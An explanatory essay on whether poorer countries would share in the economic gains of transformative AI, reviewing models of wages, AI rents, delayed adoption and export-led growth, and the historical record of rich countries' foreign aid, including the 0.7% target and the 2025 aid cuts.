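# Sharing the gains of advanced AI with poorer countries: what the record of rich countries shows

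## The question and the argument from the past

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by doing most of the work people now do. If it comes, the companies that own it could receive a very large share of the world's income, and most of them are in a few countries. Those countries' governments could tax the profits and support citizens whose wages had fallen. People elsewhere would have no claim to that tax revenue. Some might do well anyway, by buying cheap AI services or selling things the AI industry needs. Others might depend on benefit sharing, meaning any arrangement in which countries leading in AI give other countries money, access to AI or the means to build it.

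Would the leading countries keep such an arrangement going? One argument is based on how rich countries have behaved in the past. They have had decades of chances to help much poorer countries through aid, debt relief, trade rules and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, vaccines. If they mostly passed up those chances, or helped on terms that suited themselves, poorer countries would be unwise to stake their future on the generosity of the same governments.

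### Wages, profits and who can tax them

AI has not yet changed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, and saw no apparent effect on the job market so far. But she warned that AI could reduce labour income, increase inequality and erode the tax base. Economists who study transformative AI worry about much more severe versions of the same problems.

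*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which machines do every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. The paper predicts that, past that point, labour's share of income will fall steeply as AI becomes more capable and cheaper to run. Whether mass unemployment follows depends, among other things, on progress in robotics and on whether people will accept work at any wage.

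Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and its workers receive 60. If AI doubles output and the wage bill rises to 72, workers earn a fifth more, but their share drops from 60% to 36% and owners' income more than triples. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives the conditions for this. AI raises wages by increasing output per worker and lowers them by taking over work that people do. Which effect is larger depends on σ, a measure of how easily AI substitutes for labour. Labour's share falls whenever σ is above 1, but wages fall only when σ is above 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, in production. That threshold is 3 if α is one third, a common textbook value, and wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

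Either way, who owns the capital and which government can tax it matter more than before. Part of the owners' income would be AI rents, meaning income from models, chips and data centres beyond what their owners need to keep supplying them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that most advanced chips are in a handful of developed countries, and that the large majority of frontier model companies have their headquarters in a few rich countries. Those countries can set the tax rates, while the rest of the world pays to use the technology.

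*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) illustrates the difference with two cases. In one, modelled on the United Kingdom, foreigners own the AI and reinvest their profits in British assets until they own close to 70% of the country's capital stock. In the other, modelled on the United States, the owners live in the country and the foreign share stays flat. This makes inequality among Americans higher, but a 5% wealth tax lowers it to about the level of the British case because the tax reaches resident owners. The same tax fails against foreign owners. This is only a simulation, but a low-income country would probably find it harder to tax foreign owners than Britain would, since Britain is rich and has an experienced tax authority.

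### How far apart countries are now

The usual yardstick is gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents in a year. The World Bank sorts countries by GNI per person. On the thresholds listed by Our World in Data, a low-income country had $1,175 or less per person in 2025 and a high-income country more than $14,375. The World Bank's estimates for 2025 look like this for a few countries:

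| Country | GNI per person, 2025 (US$) | US figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 88,810 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 54,550 | 1.6 |
| China | 14,230 | 6 |
| India | 2,760 | 32 |
| Nigeria | 1,360 | 65 |
| Ethiopia | 1,110 | 80 |
| Malawi | 600 | 148 |
| Burundi | 240 | 370 |

China has leading AI developers but fell $145 short of the high-income line, so the rich countries and the countries leading in AI are not quite the same group. The table overstates the gap in living standards, because it converts incomes at smoothed exchange rates and most things cost less in Malawi than in America. For transfers, though, exchange rates are the relevant measure. One per cent of the average American income is $888, which is more than the average annual income in Malawi.

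Since 1987 the share of economies that count as low-income has fallen from 30% to 11%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). The number of people in extreme poverty, now defined as living on less than $3 a day, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* page credits this largely to economic growth in East and South Asia, but reports that progress has slowed a great deal over the past decade. The Bank expects more extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless growth per person speeds up. AI could help or hurt efforts to reduce poverty. According to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026), Georgieva told reporters in August that this risk was "most profound" in developing economies, but also that countries in the AI supply chain were among the first to gain.

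### Why a border matters

Rich countries redistribute far more within their own borders than to poorer countries. The OECD's *Social spending* page puts average public social spending across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 20% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2019 and 23% in 2020. Official development assistance (ODA), the OECD's measure of government aid to developing countries, has been well under 1% of donors' combined income for decades.

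The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* says that AI's distributive problems have fairly straightforward answers in the abstract, because taxes and safety nets already exist, but asks whether the global poor would be included. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) explain the difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. When the winners and losers from a new technology live in the same country, its government can in principle tax the winners to compensate the losers, but when a whole country loses, there may be too few winners at home to tax.

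The compensation would then have to come from a foreign government, over which people in poorer countries have little influence. They don't vote in the giving country. They pay no taxes there, so its treasury loses nothing directly when they get poorer, and they can't shut down its economy by striking. A pensioner in Ohio can help vote out a senator who cuts pensions, but a farmer in Malawi who loses a cash grant funded by the US government can't vote out the politicians who cut it, and usually has no court to go to either.

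This contrast can be overstated. AI would weaken workers at home too, because a strike has little force when machines can do the job, though workers would still have the vote. And some foreign governments have more leverage over donors than an appeal to conscience, because they own minerals, host a military base or sit on a migration route.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from the past runs as follows:

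1. Rich countries could long ago have ended much of the world's severe poverty at small cost to themselves.
2. They gave little.
3. What they did give, they gave on terms that suited them.
4. The motives behind this conduct would survive the arrival of transformative AI.
5. Poorer countries should therefore not rely on goodwill for a share of AI's gains.

The claims about cost, amounts and terms are factual, and budgets, treaties and delivery figures can confirm or refute them. The claim that the motives would survive is an inference, first from past conduct to the reasons behind it, and then from those reasons to a world nobody has seen. The conclusion is practical advice, and it also depends on a premise missing from the list, that poorer countries would need transfers.

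There is now a decent estimate of the cost. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries with half of the world's poor to estimate that cutting the poverty rate there from 12% to 1% with cash payments would cost $170 billion a year. If each household's exact income were known, it would cost less than a fifth of that, but real programmes have to guess incomes from things like the material of a roof, so they overpay some families and need extra money to reach others. A universal basic income would cost about five times as much as the targeted payments. Extending the targeted payments to the whole world would cost roughly 0.3% of global GDP. *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost* (Levitt, 2026) gives this as $318 billion a year, a seventh of what the world spends on alcohol.

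*End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026), written by a working group and published by the Brookings Institution, calls the sum a "rounding error". The group concedes that most trials of cash transfers have been small, that nobody has tested what a national programme would do to exchange rates, and that cash does not build roads or staff clinics. In Kenya, cash worth about 15% of the local economy barely moved prices, which is encouraging, but that was at the level of villages. Levitt describes the study in terms of an older poverty line of $2.15 a day, and lifting people to today's $3 line would cost more. Both the study and the Brookings paper also have ties to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. One of the study's authors co-founded it, and Faye runs it.

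None of this overturns the claim that ending most extreme poverty would be cheap now, but the words "long ago" are harder to defend. In 1990 there were almost three times as many extremely poor people, the world economy was much smaller, and poor countries did not have the mobile phones that now make it practical to pay remote households. The cost would have been a larger share of income, and the money would have been harder to deliver. Rich countries could certainly have done a great deal in 1990, but the 0.3% figure does not describe what it would have cost them then.

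A government that gives little may be indifferent, or its voters may doubt that the money reaches the people it is meant for. Indifference would probably persist after advanced AI arrives, but doubt might fade. Kharas and colleagues credit AI, along with digital payments and phones, with making it easier to get money to the right people. The main reply to the argument from the past is that donors who had become far richer could also give far more without noticing the loss.

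Still, the advice at the end holds even if rich countries mean well. A transfer with only a 5% chance of ending in any given year has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Those are terrible odds for a country whose people have come to live on that money.

### Two people who make it

One essay makes the argument about aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its controllers want. The essayist thinks people are decent to friends and trading partners but very rarely go out of their way to help strangers, and so expects whoever controls such AI to use nearly all of it to satisfy their own wants. Some readers hope the future will be rich enough for everybody to have plenty. The essayist compares them to a peasant in 1023 who imagines that by 2023 the French will be so rich that nobody outside France will die of a preventable disease.

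It is a good comparison. France became richer than that peasant could have imagined, yet preventable diseases still kill people in poor countries, so wealth in one place does not guarantee help for another. But the peasant would not have been entirely wrong to hope, because extreme poverty has fallen by almost two thirds since 1990, mostly through growth in Asia rather than gifts. The essay also claims that the median American puts nothing toward fighting global poverty, which may be true of private donations but leaves out the taxes that pay for government aid.

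The other statement, about politics, comes from a founder of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, an American group that collects policy ideas for spreading AI's gains. City Journal's *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution* lists the journalist Dylan Matthews, the political strategist Morris Katz and the pollster David Shor among the group's board members. It criticises the group for planning how to divide the gains before making sure that the technology spreads widely enough to produce them. The founder, speaking personally, would ideally want a safety net for people in all countries. But the main AI companies are in the United States, so that is the country able to tax them or take a stake in them, and the founder calls the politics of American foreign aid "unbelievably bleak". The founder promises to back a system of global sharing as soon as a path to one appears.

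The essayist is pessimistic about human nature, and if that view is right, waiting will not help. The founder is pessimistic about one country in one period, and an election or two could change that. According to the argument, though, poorer countries should avoid a transfer that depends on the outcome of those elections.

### Goodwill transfers and durable transfers

A *goodwill transfer* is one that the giver can cut or stop without breaking an enforceable obligation or suffering serious harm. A *durable transfer* continues after the giver's government, mood or interests change, because stopping it is illegal, would seriously harm the giver, or is outside the giver's control. Neither definition depends on motive or size. A government may make a goodwill transfer for commercial reasons, and a parliament may create a durable one out of generosity by passing a law that binds its less generous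 successors. A large aid programme that a minister can cancel is still a goodwill transfer.

Five questions help to place any particular case:

- What did the giver promise?
- In what legal form did it make the promise? A speech, a pledge at a conference and a ratified treaty are very different things.
- What did it deliver, how much of it and how late?
- Whose interest did the transfer serve?
- What did it cost the giver to stop, or what would it have cost?

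If donors required aid money to go to their own exporters, that supports the charge that rich countries helped on terms that suited them. But a transfer that also benefits the giver may last longer, because the people at home who gain from it will defend it.

The answers could also weaken the argument. If donors gave a larger share of their income as they grew richer, or kept paying through recessions and changes of government without being obliged to, goodwill would be more reliable than the argument implies. And if legally binding promises failed about as often as voluntary ones, poorer countries would gain little by insisting on a treaty.

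## Whether the gains would reach poorer countries through markets

Poorer countries would need little help from transfers if they could get a good share of AI's gains through markets. Mobile phones reached most of Africa this way. Handsets got cheap, companies built networks and customers paid for them. AI might spread in much the same way, and some of it already has.

### Expertise, imports and inventions

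The most promising route is probably expertise. Many poorer countries have too few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and training more takes decades. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* collects cases in which AI has filled part of the gap at low cost. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced almost a year's worth of learning, for about $5 a pupil. In Bangladesh, AI medical imaging let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560.

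A country does not need its own data centres to use tools like these, but they don't work equally well everywhere. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. In Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped only the small businesses that were already performing well. Researchers also rarely measure the benefits of such tools. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

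Poorer countries can also gain through imports. If AI lets an American software company or a Korean factory produce more cheaply, and competition forces it to pass on the savings, its customers in Ghana gain too, even if nobody there uses AI.

AI may also invent things that poorer countries badly need, such as better malaria drugs or maize that survives drought. Such inventions are often cheap to copy, so they can help people who had no part in the research. But a drug has to go through human trials, which AI does not necessarily speed up, and then somebody has to pay for it. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, points out that even if AI produced pills that cured every disease, people on very low incomes would still struggle to buy them.

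### A lifeline or a great divergence

The World Bank is optimistic. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, urges developing economies to seize the lifeline. The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The technology could make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, compared with 18.7% in rich ones. So poorer countries have less to lose and almost as much to gain, at least from the AI that exists now.

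The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried. Its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, Philip Schellekens, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, expects inequality to rise because richer countries have the skills, networks and institutions to profit from AI, and the money to retrain workers who lose their jobs to it. Viet Nam and the Philippines, which lack that money, could lose jobs in vulnerable industries. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people already use AI tools in some high-income economies, but only about 5% do in many low-income countries.

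The World Bank and the UNDP disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Bank also warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries, and the UNDP says that good policy could prevent this. The Bank mostly compares a poor country that uses AI with the same country without it, while the UNDP compares poor countries with rich ones. A poor country could easily gain from AI and still fall further behind rich countries.

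In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies still grow faster than advanced ones, but their lead shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they catch up more slowly than they would without AI.

### Equal wages and unequal incomes

Those estimates assume that AI helps with some jobs and replaces others. A theoretical model from 2026 assumes instead that AI can do all skilled work. It applies the Heckscher-Ohlin framework, which economists have used for about a century to study how trade affects wages. In this model, AI makes wages in rich and poor countries more equal.

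The model has two regions, North and South, and two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled, roughly those with and without much formal education. The North has more skilled workers. Each region exports goods that make heavy use of the kind of worker it has in abundance, as Taiwan exports microchips and Bangladesh exports T-shirts. Because these goods sell at a single world price, trade pushes pay for the same kind of work to the same level everywhere. The North is richer only because more of its people are skilled and skilled workers earn more than unskilled ones. Economists call this difference in pay the skill premium.

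If AI can replace any skilled worker but can't pick coffee or sew a shirt, skilled work becomes abundant and its price falls as the supply of AI grows. Unskilled work becomes more valuable because the economy still needs it alongside the cheap skilled work. If the supply of AI grows without limit, the skill premium disappears. An accountant in London then earns no more than a farm worker in Ethiopia, and the North loses its only wage advantage.

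But wages are only part of income. The money that used to go to skilled workers now goes to the owners of models, chips and data centres as AI rents. The comparison between the regions becomes:

North–South income ratio = (Northern wage + Northern AI rent per person) ÷ (Southern wage + Southern AI rent per person)

The modellers assume that the North owns 80% of AI rents. These rents then outweigh the convergence in wages, so the income gap grows. To stop AI from widening the gap, the South would have to own about two-thirds of the rents. It now owns a low single-digit share of the world's AI capital, so even the 20% of rents assumed for it is generous.

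A made-up example shows why the threshold is so high. Imagine 100 people, 20 in the North and 80 in the South, with Northern incomes one and a half times Southern ones. AI then brings everyone's wage to $1,000 and creates $100,000 in rents. If the North owns 80% of the rents, each Northerner receives $4,000 on top of the wage and each Southerner receives $250. Incomes are then $5,000 and $1,250, so the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 4. To bring it back to 1.5, the South would need about 65% of the rents. It needs most of them because it has most of the people, but less than its 80% share of the population because equal wages have already closed some of the gap.

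The threshold is lower if AI rents are small compared with wages, or if differences in skill made the original gap wider. Two-thirds is therefore a rough guide at best, but today's ownership is far from it.

The modellers admit several other limits:

- Pay for the same work differs enormously between countries in reality, and differences in skill explain only about half of the gap in incomes. Even if the skill premium vanished, much of the gap in wages would remain.
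- AI might make skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them. In that case Northern wages would pull further ahead.
- The model has no growth or investment, and no country in it ever moves into better industries.
- Large rents require market power. If many companies sold unlimited AI labour, competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it, which is mostly electricity, and the benefit would go to users.

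The last of these could change the conclusion, because in a highly competitive AI market, wages in the South would converge with those in the North without the large rents that undo the convergence. In the model as it stands, the South probably still gets richer in absolute terms, since it gains cheap access to the skilled work it lacks.

### The export ladder

The South does well on wages in that model because AI is better at accounting than at sewing. If robots could sew cheaply, poorer countries might lose their usual way of getting rich.

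The Argument describes this as a ladder. Britain industrialised through textiles, and almost every country that developed later started there too. Making clothes takes simple machines and many workers, so even a very poor country can do it, and the jobs attract people whose alternative is subsistence farming. The factories earn foreign currency, people learn how to run production, and the country moves on to more complicated goods. Japan climbed faster than Britain, South Korea faster than Japan, and China faster than South Korea. This depended on foreign customers having a reason to buy from places with cheap labour. People may keep paying for a human yoga teacher, but they don't care whether a person made their socks, so that market would move to robots as soon as they were cheaper.

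Korinek and Stiglitz had raised a similar concern in 2021, warning that AI could weaken the advantage poorer countries get from cheap labour and worsen their terms of trade, meaning the price of what they sell relative to the price of what they buy. A country can suffer from this even if its own factories never change, because the shirts it exports sell for less.

So far the evidence is mixed, and it comes more from services than from factories. According to the World Bank, jobs outsourced to developing countries through one large online freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making these workers more productive, and some find no effect.

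Low wages also protect factory jobs for a while. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run and replaces one worker. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. To compete with workers in Lilongwe, the robot would have to become 25 times cheaper or do the work of 25 people. If its cost halved every three years, it would become 25 times cheaper in about 14 years. Factory work might therefore remain a way for poorer countries to grow richer well into a period of rapid automation in rich countries. But investors might be reluctant to build a garment factory in Malawi if they expected robots to undercut it before it had paid for itself.

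Poorer countries have other ways to earn money from abroad. Workers can migrate, but The Argument expects rich countries to admit fewer of them once they need less labour. Countries can also sell minerals and fuel, which an economy full of machines would need in large amounts. But whoever controls the government could collect the income from automated mines without needing local workers or sharing anything with them, which would give rivals a strong reason to attempt a coup. The essay allows that cheap AI tools could instead help poorer countries build industries that sell to their own people. It reasons from history, without a model or estimates, so it doesn't show how many countries would lose or how much.

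### Growth without workers

Poorer countries have usually caught up by bringing modern machines and methods to people who didn't have them. A worker with a shovel produces far more after getting an excavator, but a second excavator adds little. Capital therefore raises output most where labour is plentiful and machines are scarce, which is one reason the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about the past 75 years.

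Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this would slow or stop under full automation. If the excavator drives itself, it is no more useful in a country full of underemployed people than anywhere else, so poorer countries would lose what made investment in them especially productive. Following Korinek and Stiglitz, Trammell and Patel expect that, to a first approximation, relative incomes would then stay in proportion to the capital each country started with.

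When machines produce everything, a country's capital grows at roughly the rate of return multiplied by the share of the return it reinvests. Suppose one country begins with $100,000 of capital per person and another with $5,000, and both grow at 15% a year. After ten years they have about $405,000 and $20,000. The poorer country has four times as much capital per person as before, but the richer country still has 20 times as much as the poorer one. If the richer country reinvests a larger share of its income or earns better returns, the ratio rises.

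Natural resources would help some countries. Trammell and Patel put the resource share of world income at around 5%, with few signs of an increase, and conclude that resources could not restore catch-up growth in general. Foreigners also own much of the resource wealth in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. Still, 5% of world income is many times what the poorest countries earn now, so resources alone could let a small country catch up if it has a mineral that everybody needs.

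Fully automated factories could be built almost anywhere, including places with no skilled workers, so poorer countries might attract many of them. But a factory is worth much less to its host country when it employs nobody. The profits belong to the owners, and if the country taxes those profits heavily, the owners can build their next factory elsewhere.

The weak point in this argument is that it assumes full automation. As long as production still needs people for some important tasks, machines remain more useful where there are people to do them, and some catch-up growth can continue. Trammell and Patel say explicitly that they are exploring what follows from full automation, and they make no claim about when it will come.

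### The cost of arriving ten years late

Coefficient Giving's model produces a widening gap under a milder assumption, that poorer countries eventually automate as thoroughly as rich ones, only later. The essay compares the countries to two Tour de France cyclists who stay 30 seconds apart as they go into a descent. The distance between them grows because both are riding much faster.

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do:

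Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, growth speeds up because output depends less on labour, which grows slowly, and more on machines, which an economy can keep building. In the central scenario, f follows an S-shaped curve over 15 years and growth reaches about 18% a year under full automation. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years behind.

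The gains would reach poorer countries late for several reasons. Machines are expensive, and borrowing to buy them costs more in poor countries. Low wages, as in Lilongwe, make automation less worthwhile. Factories also need reliable power, internet connections and experienced managers, which are scarcer there. If these disadvantages make machines ten times less attractive relative to labour, and machine costs halve every three years, the delay would be about ten years.

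The spread of earlier technologies provides a rough check on that figure. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, and found that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. But poor countries then used new technologies much less intensively than rich ones did, and that gap has been growing. Smartphones, which cost far less than an automated factory, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

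After 25 years, average income in the developing world outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay, because a country that automated immediately would by then have had ten more years of growth at the full rate. If AI adds about 16 percentage points a year to growth, those ten years multiply income by four or five. Coefficient Giving values shortening the delay by one year at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of current annual world output.

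The factor of five compares poorer countries' incomes with what they could have been, not with what they are today. In the model, these countries still get much richer, but later. The gap could then stay at the level it had reached, keep growing, or close if the boost to growth is temporary and latecomers eventually get it too. Poorer countries could also start to grow faster than rich ones. Even if the gap closes, billions of people will have spent years on much lower incomes than necessary.

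The estimate depends heavily on robots automating physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that if AI automates only office work, the takeoff ends early and poorer countries can specialise in physical work, much as in the Heckscher-Ohlin model. But a fixed delay may be too optimistic for the poorest countries, because it assumes that they finish the transition. Mali, the essay's own example, has still not finished it two centuries after the Industrial Revolution. Its income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

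### Why the OECD's numbers are so much smaller

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, a paper for the OECD, estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade. That would leave incomes about 1% higher after ten years at the bottom of the range and 10% higher at the top. Their method has three main ingredients:

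Productivity gain in a sector = gain on each task × share of tasks AI can help with × increase in the share of firms using AI

The estimate uses a 30% gain on each task, based on experiments with workers. If AI can help with 40% of the tasks in an industry, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points over a decade, productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or just under 5%, over that decade. In the central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did.

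The team then put these gains into a model of world trade with 76 countries and 45 industries. *Global Trade Linkages and the Cross-Country Distribution of the Gains from AI*, a summary of the work, puts Mexico and Colombia near the bottom of the range of gains and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg near the top. Cheaper imports and other effects of foreign AI account for up to half of the gains in some Latin American and eastern European countries, which gives some support to the optimistic view about imports.

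But a country that fails to adopt AI itself gains little through trade. When Filippucci and colleagues modelled one country at a time going without AI while all the others used it, the median OECD country gained only about 0.03 percentage points a year. Its imports got cheaper, but its exporters lost sales to foreign competitors or had to cut their prices. Learning from trading partners could help. Under a deliberately strong assumption about such learning, Mexico's gains roughly triple, though the ranking of countries barely changes. The team publish no results for countries outside the OECD and the G20, such as Malawi and Ethiopia.

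The assumptions behind these results differ a great deal:

| Model or argument | What AI does | Who gets the profits | Result for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckscher-Ohlin model | Replaces skilled workers only | Owners, 80% in the North | Probably richer, but further behind |
| Trammell | Replaces all workers | Owners of capital | Catch-up slows or ends |
| Coefficient Giving | Automates production, ten years later in poorer countries | Not part of the model | A fifth of the income they would have had without the delay |
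| Filippucci and colleagues | Makes some tasks 30% more productive | Competition passes gains on to users | Small gains, usually smaller than in rich countries |

The assumed boost to growth explains most of the difference between the OECD's numbers and Coefficient Giving's. If AI added 0.95 points a year instead of 16, a ten-year delay would cost a poorer country about 9% of its income instead of 80%. Profits also matter. Filippucci and colleagues leave the companies that make AI out of their model because they expect competition to keep prices low unless strong and lasting monopolies emerge. This removes the AI rents that drive the Heckscher-Ohlin result. They also assume that the share of people in work stays the same, which rules out mass unemployment.

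For the next few years, the OECD's approach is probably the better guide, though it may be too cautious. One of its measures of what AI can help with reflects the abilities of language models in 2023, and today's systems can do far more. The approach is much less useful for judging transformative AI, which it largely excludes by assumption. Coefficient Giving's central scenario also deserves plenty of doubt, because growth of 18% a year would be unprecedented for a rich economy. But whatever the exact rate, countries that adopt AI later fall further behind while it is speeding up growth in the leading countries.

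### What each outcome would mean for transfers

If AI's effects are as modest as the OECD estimates, there is no special need for AI transfers. Poor countries would still be poor, and the case for helping them would be about the same as it is now.

In the Heckscher-Ohlin and adoption-delay models, poorer countries gain in absolute terms but fall further behind. Transfers could then share the gains more fairly or deliver them sooner. In the delay model, poorer countries might benefit most from power lines, machines and cheap loans that let them automate sooner. In the Heckscher-Ohlin model, they need a claim on AI rents, either through ownership or payments from the countries that have ownership. If the payments stopped, people would lose a great deal, but many would still be better off than today.

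Falling behind can also harm poorer countries directly. The World Bank warns, for example, that data centres could push up energy prices. A family in a country that imports its fuel might earn a little more and still afford less, because it is competing with much richer buyers for energy.

Absolute losses are most likely in countries that depend on garment exports, call centres or money sent home by migrants, and have few minerals and little capital. None of the models predicts that a whole country will end up poorer than it is now. The case for that outcome comes from the argument about the export ladder, and holds only if cheap robots arrive before AI's other benefits have made up for the lost work. A country could also gain on average while its factory workers lose their livelihoods.

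In those countries, transfers would have to replace wages that people already live on. They would need to start soon after the factories closed and continue every year. The governments paying for them would no longer need those countries' workers and might want very little else the countries could offer.

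## Foreign aid

Governments already send money to poorer countries every year through their aid budgets. The payments are far smaller than a country would need to replace its lost wages, but they have continued for more than sixty years, through booms, recessions and many changes of government. No treaty sets the amount, so each donor's parliament or cabinet has been free to choose it.

### The 0.7% target

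In 1958 the World Council of Churches suggested that rich countries send 1% of their income to poorer ones. According to the OECD, every member of its committee of donor governments accepted that figure during the 1960s. But the figure included private investment, which governments cannot control or predict. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen estimated how much outside money developing economies needed to grow at a desirable rate, and his work led to a proposed target of 0.75% for government money alone. In 1969 a commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, settled on 0.7%, to be reached by 1975, or by 1980 at the latest.

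The UN General Assembly adopted the 0.7% aid target on 24 October 1970. In the wording reproduced by Development Initiatives, each economically advanced country would "exert its best efforts" to reach it by the middle of the decade. A government that tries and fails has kept that promise, and the resolution includes no test for whether a government tried. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not legally binding. The United States supported the general aims but refused to commit to targets or timetables, and Switzerland, then outside the UN, did not adopt the target.

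Governments have repeated the promise many times since. In 2005 the fifteen older members of the European Union gave themselves until 2015 to keep it, and ten of them missed the deadline. In 2015 the UN reaffirmed the promise in its new development goals. AidWatch Canada's *Overview of DAC donors' ODA financing for development cooperation* (2017) quotes the text, which describes the promise as a commitment by "many developed countries" and includes a smaller target of 0.15% to 0.20% for aid to the least developed countries (LDCs), those the UN lists as the poorest and most vulnerable.

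Few donors have ever reached the 0.7% target. According to the development news site Devex, Sweden reached it in 1974, the Netherlands in 1975, Norway in 1976, Denmark in 1978 and Luxembourg in 2000. Finland reached it only in 1991, and Germany was above it in 2023. According to Global Issues' *Official global foreign aid shortfall*, donors gave $3.62 trillion between 1970 and the early 2010s and fell $4.98 trillion short, at 2012 prices. They therefore gave about 42% of what the target implied.

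Britain went furthest towards making the target binding. It reached 0.7% in 2013, and two years later Parliament passed the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*, which made it a minister's legal duty to meet the target every year. But a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament, and under the Act the failure does not make anything the government does unlawful. Without having to repeal the Act, the government cut aid to 0.5% of GNI in 2021 and has since decided to cut it to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence.

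### Did donors give more as they grew richer?

The table compares the donors' average with American output per person, adjusted for inflation. It uses the American figure as a stand-in for donors' incomes because the group of donors has changed over time. Japan grew much faster than the United States over the period, and Britain grew somewhat slower.

| Year | Donors' average aid, % of GNI | US output per person, 2017 dollars (rounded) |
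|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.51 | 19,000 |
| 1970 | 0.33 | 26,000 |
| 1980 | 0.35 | 32,000 |
| 1990 | 0.33 | 40,000 |
| 2000 | 0.22 | 50,000 |
| 2010 | 0.31 | 54,000 |
| 2020 | 0.33 | 61,000 |
| 2024 | 0.34 | 69,000 |
| 2025 | 0.26 | 70,000 |

Aid as a share of donor countries' national income fell during the 1960s, stayed near a third of one per cent for two decades, dropped after the Cold War and then recovered. In 2018 the OECD changed how it counts loans, from cash paid out minus repayments to only the gift portion of each loan, but this makes little difference to the average.

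Between 1960 and 2024, income per person in donor countries more than tripled, but the share given as aid fell from about half of one per cent to about a third of one per cent. This counts against the hope that countries become more generous as they get richer, at least at the incomes seen so far. Aid per person in donor countries still more than doubled, as the table shows, because incomes grew by more than enough to offset the smaller share. If donors held their share steady, a much larger economy would yield much more aid.

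The share of income that individual donors gave changed a lot over time. Canada gave 0.16% of its income in 1960 and 0.54% in 1975, according to House of Commons of Canada figures. In 2001, when Canadians were far richer than in 1975, the share fell to its lowest level since the target was adopted.

### The cuts of 2025

Aid from OECD donors fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, to $174.3 billion. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) calls this the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also gave less, making 2025 the first year in which all five of the biggest donors cut aid at once. In total, 26 of 34 donors reduced their aid.

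Donors also cut direct aid to the poorest countries, by 25.8% for the least developed countries and by 26.3% for sub-Saharan Africa. American contributions to the UN system fell by 87.2%. Core funding for the World Bank rose by 6.4% because donors were still paying instalments on pledges from earlier years.

Donor economies grew by 1.7% in 2025, so a recession explains none of that year's fall in aid. In 2020, when those economies shrank by 4.1%, aid rose by 4%.

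The OECD projects that aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014 (*ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term*, 2026). By 2028, it expects aid to be 9.9% below its 2025 level, at 0.21% of GNI. If donors kept giving the same share of GNI as in 2025, aid would instead grow by 4.4% over those three years. The projections are based partly on what governments told the OECD and assume no change in generosity where a government has published no plans, so they may overstate aid in 2027 and 2028.

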